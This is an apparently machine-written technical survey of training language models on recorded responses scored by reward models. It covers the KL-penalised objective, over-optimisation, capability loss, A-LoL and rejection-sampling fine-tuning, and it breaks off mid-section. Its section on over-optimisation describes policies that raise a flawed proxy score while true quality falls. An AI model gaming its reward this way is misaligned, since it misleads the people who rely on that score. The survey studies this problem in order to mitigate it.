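# Training language models on off-policy feedback from reward models, and the effect on their general capabilities

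## Reward models, recorded responses and the cost to other abilities

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, a stage called post-training. Some of the qualities they want, such as clarity in an explanation, can't be defined by a written rule. So developers collect comparisons between responses, train a second model (the reward model) to predict the results of such comparisons, and use its scores to train the language model.

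The reward model may score responses that the language model writes during training, or existing responses from people, other models, or an earlier version of the same model. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Responses from any source other than the current policy are off-policy data.

Training on existing responses is simple because the language model does not have to generate any during the run. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) advises most practitioners to start with existing comparisons of responses, although methods that generate responses during training performed slightly better in several studies that Lambert reviews.

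Either kind of training can make a model more pleasant in conversation but worse at other tasks, such as arithmetic. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) credits the term to the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The InstructGPT team tried to recover the lost abilities by mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the training.

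### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two responses, and a mark on the response that a person or a judging model chose. Most reward models turn pairs into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Each response has a score r, and the probability of a choice depends on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

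The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88.

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a single number. Training then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. For one pair, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). It is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on training.

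The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score on a prompt does not change the result. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats reward functions that differ only in this way as equivalent. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another, which matters for any method that compares raw scores across prompts. The score also has no error bar, even when the response is unlike anything in the training comparisons.

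Instead of using a trained reward model, many projects prompt a general language model to compare or grade responses. Such a judge model has its own biases. Lambert notes, for example, that GPT-4 favours long answers and answers that resemble its own. For mathematics and code, a program can often provide a verifiable reward by checking the answer against a known solution or a test.

### The common objective and its optimum

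Maximising the score alone would let the policy wander anywhere. The usual objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response that the policy π writes, and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities become more different. β (beta) is the penalty per unit of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves some variety in its responses so that it doesn't collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

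This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Maximising this is the same as dividing it by −β and minimising the result, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. The expression being averaged equals log(π/π*) − log Z(x), and the average of log(π/π*) is the KL divergence of π from π*. Since Z(x) does not depend on the policy, only the divergence is left to minimise. Its minimum is zero, which it reaches only when π equals π*.

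For example, a prompt might have three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by e^0 = 1, e^1 ≈ 2.72 and e^2 ≈ 7.39. The products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum of 2.15 gives the new distribution. With β = 0.5, the multipliers become 1, 7.39 and 54.6.

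| | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Response B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Response C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Expected reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| KL divergence from reference | | 0 | 0.30 | 1.06 |

At β = 1 the middling response B is still the most likely, because C's starting probability was so much lower. Halving β raises C's probability to two thirds. Doubling every reward would have the same effect, since the rewards and β appear in the formula only as the ratio r/β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

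For a real language model, nobody can compute the optimum directly, because Z(x) sums over every possible text. Training methods differ mostly in how they avoid computing this sum. Online reinforcement learning samples responses, scores them and makes the better ones more probable. DPO (direct preference optimisation) rearranges the formula so that Z(x) cancels and the policy can learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

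### Whose responses, and how fresh

Much of the literature conflates the distinction between on-policy and off-policy training with the one between online and offline training. The first depends on whether the current policy or another source generated the responses. The second depends on whether the dataset keeps growing during training or is fixed beforehand. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explicitly.

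In practice, the distinction between offline and online training doesn't always match the one between off-policy and on-policy data. If a developer samples responses from a model, scores them, freezes the dataset and trains the same model on it, the training is offline, but the data are on-policy for the first update. With every later update, the model moves further from the version that generated them. If the developer instead collects new samples after every hundred updates, the training is online in the ordinary sense, yet nearly all of the updates use text from a slightly outdated policy.

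Common arrangements range from the most off-policy data to the most on-policy. The most off-policy use other models' responses. Lambert reports that the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the chosen responses from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Others use samples from the model's own starting point, which is how Rafailov and colleagues originally described the data for DPO. A more on-policy option is to refresh the samples in rounds. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, for example, Tajwar and colleagues (2024) generated new pairs from the current policy after a set number of updates and discarded the old ones. The most on-policy arrangement uses fresh samples at every step.

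In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) covered most of this scale by varying one setting, s, the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model. In offline training, s is infinite, so the starting model writes all the responses. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with the DPO loss. One set of runs used mathematics problems and a program that checked the answers, and another used ordinary chat prompts and a reward model. For the mathematics runs, the table shows accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 problems. For the chat runs, it shows the win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4o.

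| Updates between refreshes | Mathematics runs: MATH500 (%) | Chat runs: AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| 100 | 58.9 | not reported (unstable) |
| 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| 5 | not reported | 58.5 |
| 1 (fully online) | 58.7 | 62.8 |

Offline training helped, and any refreshing helped much more. The differences among the refreshed mathematics runs are about the size of the standard errors, so a policy a hundred updates out of date did no visible harm there, and the harm came from never refreshing. These results all come from one starting model of modest size.

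### Over-optimising a flawed reward

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so training against it can raise the expected score while making the responses worse for people. In the worked example, suppose that the score of 2 for response C is a mistake, and that people would rate it 0, the same as A. As β falls from infinity (the reference model) to 1 and then to 0.5, the expected score from the reward model rises from 0.50 to 1.06 to 1.59, but the expected value to people rises from 0.30 to 0.38 and then falls to 0.27. A little optimisation helps because it moves probability from A to B, but further optimisation moves too much probability to C, which the reward model overrates.

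Reward over-optimisation is the part of training where the proxy score still rises while the true reward falls. Lambert points out that this differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy improves its reward model score on new prompts too, but that score is the wrong thing to optimise.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the effect measurable. Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every point of a training run, so they let a "gold" reward model play the part of the people. It labelled the data, proxy reward models learned from those labels, and policies trained against the proxies. The gold score could then serve as the truth throughout. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score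 in reinforcement learning followed the curve

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the size of the proxy model and its dataset (b is not the β of the objective). The curve rises, peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and falls. A KL penalty did not lift it. The penalty bought a higher proxy score at a given divergence and no measurable improvement in the gold score, which is awkward for the view that the penalty keeps the policy out of trouble.

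Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. GPT-4 has known biases as a judge, so this is weaker evidence about human preferences than about the shape of the curve.

### Why fixed data invite it

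An offline learner has scores only for the choices recorded in its data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the danger with the simplest case, a choice among several options with unknown average payoffs. The learner averages the recorded payoffs for each option and picks the option with the highest average. The average is reliable for an option with hundreds of records, but an option with only two may come out on top by luck. Trying that option a few more times would expose the error, but an offline learner can't add to its data.

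A language model can respond to a prompt in an enormous number of ways, and a dataset typically holds only a handful of those responses. According to Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, the policy therefore drifts out of the region that the labelled responses cover and into one where the reward estimates are wrong.

The KL term is supposed to prevent this, but Huang and colleagues argue that it is too weak because it penalizes the logarithm of the probability ratio, which grows slowly. If the reference model gives a response a probability of one in a million and the policy raises it to one in ten, the KL divergence is about 1.06, the same as in the harmless-looking β = 0.5 column of the table above. But the policy now puts a tenth of its probability on text that a dataset sampled from the reference model would almost certainly not contain. Huang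 and colleagues measure coverage by the average ratio itself, without the logarithm, which is about 4.6 in the table's example and about 10,000 here.

Their remedy adds a penalty that grows with the ratio instead of its logarithm. This is a form of pessimism, in which the learner lowers its estimate of whatever the data leave uncertain, and they prove that the method withstands poor coverage. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a less demanding method, which adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the preference loss so that the policy also learns to reproduce given responses. Huang and colleagues object that the existing guarantees for this combination assume a convexity condition that large language models do not meet.

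Another problem is where offline methods apply the KL control. The divergence in the objective is an average over the policy's own responses, so measuring it requires sampling from the policy, which offline methods do not do. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, construct a case with three responses, only two of which the reference model ever produces. In a simplified version, the ideal policy gives the two recorded responses probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. A policy that gives them 0.36 and 0.54 has the same DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. The remaining 0.1 goes to the third response, which does not appear in the data.

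Song and colleagues then tested a partial fix that kept DPO's fixed preference pairs and added fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy, used only to measure and limit the KL divergence. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from about 69 to 49, and the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. Since the fix added no preference labels, at least part of the weakness of offline training in that experiment came from having no check on what the policy had begun to write.

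Sampling new responses from the policy does not fix a bad reward model, though. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw the rise and fall in online reinforcement learning, where the policy samples constantly. The reward model scores the policy's current text, but it was still trained on old comparisons. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that such a model became less accurate during policy training as the policy's samples moved away from those comparisons. Correcting the scores requires new labels as well as new text.

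### Losing abilities that the reward never measured

A policy can also improve on everything the reward measures and still lose other abilities. This can happen even when the reward is accurate, because the reward may not measure those abilities.

In the chat runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, fully online training on the reward model's scores raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 32.0% to 62.8%, and the score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, from 27.8 to 50.4. But accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Both chat benchmarks use judges that had no part in the training, and AlpacaEval corrects for length, so the chat gains probably did not come only from exploiting the reward model. The runs used fresh samples at every step, so on-policy data alone did not prevent the loss in mathematics.

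A model trained on chat and mathematics prompts together, with an answer checker scoring the mathematics, reached 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval. The order of training also mattered, as a model that had first learned from mathematics problems fell from 58.7% to 33.3% on MATH500 after further training on chat alone.

Such losses are unsurprising because both terms of the objective are averages over the training prompts. If these are all chat prompts, the KL penalty limits how far the policy's chat responses can move, but neither term limits changes to its answers to geometry problems. The same parameters produce both, so an update meant to improve chat responses can disturb the geometry answers. A larger β reduces this disturbance only indirectly, by making every update smaller, which also sacrifices some of the intended improvement.

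Developers need different evidence to detect the two failures. Over-optimisation shows up when an independent measure of the target behaviour, such as human ratings, starts to fall while the reward keeps rising. Lost abilities show up only in tests of abilities that the training did not target.

### Measuring gain and loss

Kim and colleagues define both quantities as differences between the model before and after training. Let A(π) be the quality of policy π on the target behaviour, and let C(π) be its average score on a set of benchmarks outside the target, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

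alignment gain: R = A(π) − A(π_ref)

capability loss: F = C(π_ref) − C(π)

A positive F means that the model has become worse at things the training did not target. In the chat-only run of Lanchantin and colleagues, the gain is 30.8 percentage points when A is the AlpacaEval win rate. The loss is about 10.6 points when the outside benchmarks are MATH500 and AMC23, a set of competition problems on which accuracy fell from 23.7% to 15.0%.

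For A, Kim and colleagues use preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This takes little compute because the policy doesn't have to generate any text. But ranking two existing responses is a different skill from writing a good one. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, policies trained offline were generally better at classifying preference pairs, while policies trained online wrote better responses.

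Because C is an average, gains on some benchmarks can hide a loss on another. Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and tested it on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. The average rose slightly, from 65.07 to 65.34, so by the formula there was no loss. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 74.9% to 73.6%, which small gains on other benchmarks offset. A single benchmark's score can also hide losses if the model loses some correct answers and gains as many others, so some studies compare the models before and after training item by item.

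## Weighting recorded responses by a reward model: the A-LoL experiments

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives every recorded response equal weight. With a reward model, developers can give better responses more weight. Advantage-Leftover Lunch (A-LoL) is an early, simple example. Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Leftover Lunch* as an alternative to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common online reinforcement learning method. They wanted to train on existing text using any available score, including the sum of several scores. The models they trained are now old and small, but newer methods still use A-LoL's components.

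### From a score to a weight

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and reinforcement learning can treat each token as a separate action. A-LoL instead treats the whole response as one action with one reward, so it can use any classifier or reward model that scores finished text. However, every token then gets the same credit, including those in a bad sentence of a good answer.

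Training starts with SFT on the recorded responses, which produces the reference model. The policy begins as a copy of it. The reward model scores every recorded response, but a score means little until one knows what is normal for that prompt. So Baheti and colleagues attach a small network to the frozen reference model and train it to predict V(x), the score that the reference model can expect on prompt x. The training examples are the reference model's own answers to some held-out prompts, with their scores. The advantage of a recorded response y is the difference:

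A(x, y) = r(x, y) − V(x)

A positive advantage means the recorded response scores better than the reference model's usual answer. A-LoL discards responses with a negative advantage and trains on the leftover ones, which give the method its name.

Subtracting V(x) also removes any constant that the reward model adds to all scores on a prompt, since V(x) should rise by the same amount. This matters when a dataset has only one usable response per prompt, because training then depends on how responses to different prompts are weighted relative to each other.

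The gradient of the loss, meaning the direction in which a small parameter change raises it fastest, is

−E[A(x, y) · ρ(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)], where ρ(x, y) = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

and the average runs over the recorded data. With A and ρ both set to 1, this is ordinary SFT.

The importance ratio ρ corrects for training on responses from elsewhere when the goal is a high average reward on the policy's own responses. If the policy is now twice as likely as the reference model to write a response, that response should get twice the weight. The correction is exact only when the reference model wrote the data. In the main A-LoL experiment, however, a 52-billion-parameter model wrote the responses, and the reference model was a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate them.

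The ratio is also unstable because it multiplies together the changes in probability at every token. If the policy becomes 2% more likely to choose each token of a 40-token response, the ratio is 2.2. Baheti and colleagues therefore clip it to the range from 0.1 to 1.9, and their training broke down without clipping. When they examined the ratios, 66% were above the upper limit and 23% were below the lower one, so clipping set the ratio to one of these two values for about nine responses in ten. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *RLHF in an SFT Way* that clipping keeps A-LoL from reaching the optimum of the usual KL-penalised objective.

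Baheti and colleagues tried three variants. One leaves out the ratio. Another computes and clips a separate ratio for each token, although it is called A-LoL sequence. With this variant, about three quarters of the tokens had ratios within the clipping limits.

The third, A-LoL KL, replaces the ratio with a penalty of β · log(π/π_ref) on the recorded responses. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of log(π/π_ref) is ∇ log π, and the whole update becomes (A − β) · ∇ log π. The supposed KL penalty therefore only subtracts β from every advantage. A response whose advantage is smaller than β gets a negative weight, so training lowers its probability, and nothing in the loss limits how far. This probably explains why the KL variant was unstable in some of the experiments. Du and colleagues criticise A-LoL in general for negative weights, but the standard version discards the responses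 that would receive them.

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has three responses to one prompt, with rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the expected score is 0.4. The advantages are 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, so A-LoL drops the last response. The table gives each response's share of the total weight at the start of training, when every importance ratio is 1.

| Method | Reward 0.9 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 0.2 |
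|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Weights equal to the reward | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| A-LoL, weights equal to the advantage | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| A-LoL, with sampling by advantage as well | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Exponential weights, β = 1 | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Exponential weights, β = 0.25 | 79% | 16% | 5% |

A-LoL has two rows because its standard version uses the advantage twice. It samples training examples with probability proportional to their advantage, then multiplies each example's loss by its advantage, so an example with five times the advantage of another has 25 times the influence.

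The exponential weights come from reward-weighted regression, a robotics method that Peters and Schaal described in 2007 in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*. It fits the policy to recorded actions with weights of exp(r/β). *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) replaced the reward with the advantage and capped the largest weights, which could otherwise make the gradients explode. Using advantages substantially changes the relative weights of responses to different prompts, but not each response's share of the weight within a prompt, because V(x) cancels. Peng and colleagues found that the switch to advantages improved results considerably.

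Exponential weights never reach zero, so even the worst response keeps some influence. Lowering β concentrates the weight on the best response, and in the limit training keeps only that response, as in best-of-n fine-tuning. A-LoL has no such parameter, and even doubling all the rewards and expected scores leaves each response's share of the total weight unchanged.

### Training a chat assistant

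The main experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless Assistant dataset of human-labelled preference pairs. After cleaning, 143,000 pairs remained for training. Baheti and colleagues compared 12 training methods, with three random seeds for each. Every run started from a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B that had already been trained on the same dataset. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters supplied the training scores, and a different, larger one scored the results.

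A-LoL in principle needs no preference pairs, but in this experiment it trained only on the responses that people had marked as better, so the data had already been filtered once. A-LoL then discarded about 46,000 of these responses, roughly a third. The network that estimated the expected reward for each prompt had been trained on only 280 scored answers, but the filter still removed many bad responses. Of the 50 responses with the lowest advantages, 26 were unsafe and 2 contained inappropriate opinions, and the researchers were unimpressed by the other 22. One response marked as better advised a user on how to slip peanut butter to a relative with a peanut allergy. Its reward was 0.15, compared with an expected 0.93.

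The table shows the average reward on about 8,200 test conversations. The last column shows diversity, measured as the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

| Model or responses | Average reward | Average length | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded responses, marked better | 50.3 | 46.7 | 0.773 |
| Reference model | 44.7 | 51.1 | 0.404 |
| Further SFT | 51.9 | 43.3 | 0.552 |
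| SFT weighted by reward | 54.8 | 42.7 | 0.622 |
| A-LoL without the ratio | 56.4 | 40.7 | 0.651 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 | 0.657 |
| A-LoL with per-token ratios | 57.6 | 40.1 | 0.727 |
| A-LoL KL | 57.9 | 44.0 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 66.7 | 0.503 |
| PPO | 48.0 | 16.9 | 0.546 |

Standard A-LoL gained 12.6 points over the reference model, but further SFT on the same kind of data accounts for 7.2 of them. Weighting by reward added 2.9 points, replacing the reward with a filtered advantage added 1.6, and the importance ratio added 0.9. The last gain is not much larger than the variation between seeds. Later papers differ on whether to use the ratio. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) leaves out token-level ratios because they can grow large and make training unstable, while *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*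 (2026) uses them to weight offline data before a stage of online training.

DPO had the highest average reward, but its responses were longer and more repetitive. It did better than A-LoL on most of the helpfulness prompts and worse on those meant to provoke harmful answers. A-LoL's shorter responses were not always better. When a user twice asked for information about the Turkish War of Independence, the DPO model described the war, while the A-LoL models asked what the user wanted to know.

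The PPO result is weak evidence about online training in general. The PPO model scored below plain SFT and had converged to very short, cautious replies, although its training took about six times as long as the offline runs. In later experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online training did far better than offline training on chat.

Baheti and colleagues also asked people and GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with the recorded responses marked as better. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons that the model won. Ties and comparisons in which the judge rejected both responses are counted separately.

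| Model | Safety, GPT-4 | Helpfulness, GPT-4 | Safety, people | Helpfulness, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.2 | 41.2 | 53.5 | 47.8 |
| A-LoL | 68.4 | 53.8 | 46.7 | 53.5 |
| A-LoL with per-token ratios | 73.2 | 54.7 | 63.3 | 49.3 |
| A-LoL KL | 66.2 | 45.4 | 53.5 | 48.9 |

When GPT-4 was the judge, A-LoL was fairly clearly ahead of DPO on helpfulness. The human results are much less certain. Each human safety figure comes from 43 to 49 comparisons, so its standard error is about seven percentage points, and no A-LoL variant's human win rate is reliably different from DPO's. People did, however, prefer the recorded response to DPO's response more often (42.8% of helpfulness comparisons) than to standard A-LoL's (30.7%).

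### Noisier data and several rewards

Three further tasks tested whether the filter could make up for poor data. In the first, a 1.5-billion-parameter model predicted causes and effects of everyday situations, and a classifier scored its answers. The second was writing Reddit replies, where the reward was the sum of five scores, for fluency, safety, engagement, likely upvotes and varied vocabulary. The third was dialogue based on a given passage, with a reward that included faithfulness to the passage. The training data for this task came from Wizard of Wikipedia, which contains many unfaithful responses, FaithDial, which has fewer, or both.

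| Training data | Share discarded | Reference model's reward | Best other offline method | Best A-LoL variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday situations | 32% | 84.6 | 89.4 | 93.0 |
| Reddit, upvoted replies | 36% | 2.93 | 3.03 | 3.28 |
| Reddit, downvoted replies | 48% | 2.87 | 3.05 | 3.18 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 39% | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.88 |
| FaithDial | 10% | 2.89 | 2.91 | 2.94 |
| Both dialogue datasets | 55% | 2.80 | 2.88 | 2.93 |

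In the dialogue task, A-LoL gained most over the reference model on the noisy Wizard of Wikipedia data (0.36) and least on the clean FaithDial data (0.05), where there was little to filter. On Reddit, however, the gain was slightly larger on upvoted replies (0.35) than on downvoted ones (0.31). Still, A-LoL discarded nearly half of the downvoted replies, and the model trained on the rest came close to the one trained on upvoted replies.

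Oddly, A-LoL discarded a larger share of the combined dialogue data than of either part. The likely reason is that the clean data made the reference model better than one trained on Wizard of Wikipedia alone, so fewer of the unfaithful responses could beat its expected score.

These results are weaker evidence than those from the chat assistant, because the same classifiers supplied both the training reward and the test score. The human-written responses in the FaithDial test set scored only 2.76, below the reference model trained on FaithDial. Once models outscore careful human writing, a further rise in the score is little evidence of better quality.

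### The missing benchmarks

Baheti and colleagues did not run general benchmarks on any of their models, so their results measure the alignment gain but not whether the models lost other capabilities. The chat models may have lost factual knowledge, arithmetic or programming ability. Reward, length and diversity would not reveal such a loss, because all three describe responses to prompts from the target task.

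Du and colleagues later reported some of the missing results, using A-LoL as a baseline for their own method, VAR, which weights responses exponentially by reward. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B on responses to 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions with responses from several models. A-LoL and VAR used the same reward model and the same best-scored responses, while DPO used pairs of the best and worst responses. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, HumanEval tests programming, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

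| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BIG-Bench Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.1 | 86.1 | 64.6 | 29.3 | 61.8 |
| DPO | 68.6 | 74.5 | 33.5 | 53.1 | 57.4 |
| A-LoL | 68.6 | 65.0 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 62.4 |
| VAR | 69.1 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 61.4 | 68.4 |

With A-LoL, accuracy fell by 21 percentage points in grade-school mathematics and by almost 10 in programming, but a gain of 32 points on BIG-Bench Hard offset both losses, so the training seems to have done no harm on average. It started from a base model with no instruction training, so part of the gain may come from learning to give answers in the form the test requires.

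The mathematics loss is hard to attribute to the reward weights because Du and colleagues report no model trained on the same responses with plain SFT. Ordinary imitation of UltraFeedback might have caused much of the loss. The method does seem to matter, since VAR lost 12 points on GSM8K and A-LoL lost 21. But Du and colleagues developed VAR, so they had more reason to tune it than A-LoL.

Llama2-7B, an older model, went from 1.9% to 4.1% accuracy on GSM8K after A-LoL. Its arithmetic was so poor beforehand that the benchmark could hardly have shown a loss. The original experiments used a still older 7-billion-parameter model, so a mathematics benchmark might not have shown a loss there either.

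### Other uses of recorded scores, and their common limit

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) puts the reward into the model's input. It sorts responses by reward into five equal groups and adds a token for the group before each response's prompt. The model learns what responses in each group look like, and at generation time the developer supplies the token for the best group. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its original version. With GPT-2 Large, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 52% to 3.5%, and fluency became only slightly worse. Lu and colleagues did not test knowledge or reasoning. Quark generates new responses in each round, so it is not purely offline.

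Implicit language Q-learning assigns values to single tokens instead of whole responses. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) trains a separate network to estimate Q, the expected future reward after choosing a particular token, and V, the expected future reward before the choice. During generation, the method adds a multiple of Q − V to the SFT model's log-probability for each token. Because the estimates pass back from later tokens to earlier ones, the method can combine a promising opening from one recorded sequence with a good ending from another, which weighting whole responses can't do. In a game of asking questions about a hidden image, with a penalty for questions that drew a yes or no, the method's average reward was −5.6, against −7.5 for SFT on the better dialogues and −10.9 for SFT on all of them.

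None of these methods can use recorded scores to learn something that is missing from the recorded text. Under exponential weighting, Peng and colleagues' formula for the best policy has the same form as the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, with the advantage in place of the reward and the distribution that produced the data in place of the reference model. The formula therefore gives zero probability to any response that this distribution never produces, however high its reward would have been. If all three responses in the worked example contained the same mistake in a proof, A-LoL would still give 83% of the weight to one of them. A neural network generalises and may still write a correct proof, but the scores give it no evidence for doing so. Baheti and colleagues warn that A-LoL needs data with good coverage and won't help if all of it is bad, and Snell and colleagues say much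 the same of their method. Token-level values only help a model learn new combinations of recorded parts, whereas Quark's fresh samples can include responses that the original data did not contain.

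## Fine-tuning on the best-scored samples: OpenLLaMA-3B and model averaging

Before Baheti and colleagues published A-LoL in 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic had tested whether training on human preferences damages a model's other abilities, and reached different conclusions. Both companies trained their models online, so their results can't establish the effects of training on recorded responses. But the results prompted much of the later research, including a comparison of ways to limit the damage in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model.

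### Early results from OpenAI and Anthropic

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used PPO to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. PPO on customers' prompts alone made the models worse than the original GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. The losses were most notable on SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a description) and French-to-English translation. The team therefore added a second term to the objective:

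maximise E[r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] + γ · E[log π(z)]

The first average is the usual KL-penalised reward. The second is over passages z from the pretraining text, and its coefficient γ sets how much weight training gives to predicting that text. Mixing old training data into new training this way is called replay.

Replay reduced the drops in performance on all of these benchmarks and raised HellaSwag accuracy above GPT-3's, but the models still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. People liked the responses about as much as before. Raising β was a poor substitute, because it lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores. This is unsurprising because the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts.

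In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. The small models lost accuracy on a wide range of tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than the same models without this training when the prompt contained only the question, and matched them when it also contained worked examples. Bai and colleagues gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether such training compromises the abilities of large models. They also warned that extrapolating from research on small models alone could be misleading.

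The advantage that disappeared with worked examples probably came from better instruction following, since the examples show an untrained model what kind of answer to give. The choice of benchmarks also explains some of the disagreement with OpenAI. Bai and colleagues averaged seven tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense, and left out SQuAD, DROP and translation, where InstructGPT's losses were most persistent. But both teams used HellaSwag, and their results on it conflict. PPO alone lowered OpenAI's scores, while Anthropic's two largest models improved.

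A year later, OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after training on human feedback in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams rose from 73.7% to 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed more. The score on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, rose from 67.0% to 72.0%, while the score on SAT mathematics fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. The SAT percentages are consistent with a 58-question test, on which the drop would be three questions, so the changes on individual exams may be mostly noise.

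### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, step by step

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied the losses in capability more systematically. They chose OpenLLaMA-3B, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA with three billion parameters, partly because its pretraining text is public. They first trained it to follow instructions on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and used the result as the reference model for measuring every later loss. OpenAI and Anthropic had compared their final models with pretrained ones, so their figures also include the effect of learning to follow instructions.

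For the alignment stage, Lin and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and a method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or best-of-n fine-tuning. Each round had four steps:

1. Draw a batch of 2,048 prompts.
2. Let the current model write 32 responses to each prompt, 65,536 in all.
3. Score every response with the reward model and keep only the best one for each prompt.
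4. Fine-tune the current model on the 2,048 surviving responses, exactly as in SFT.

The next round began with the updated model. After ten rounds, the model had learned from 20,480 responses out of about 655,000.

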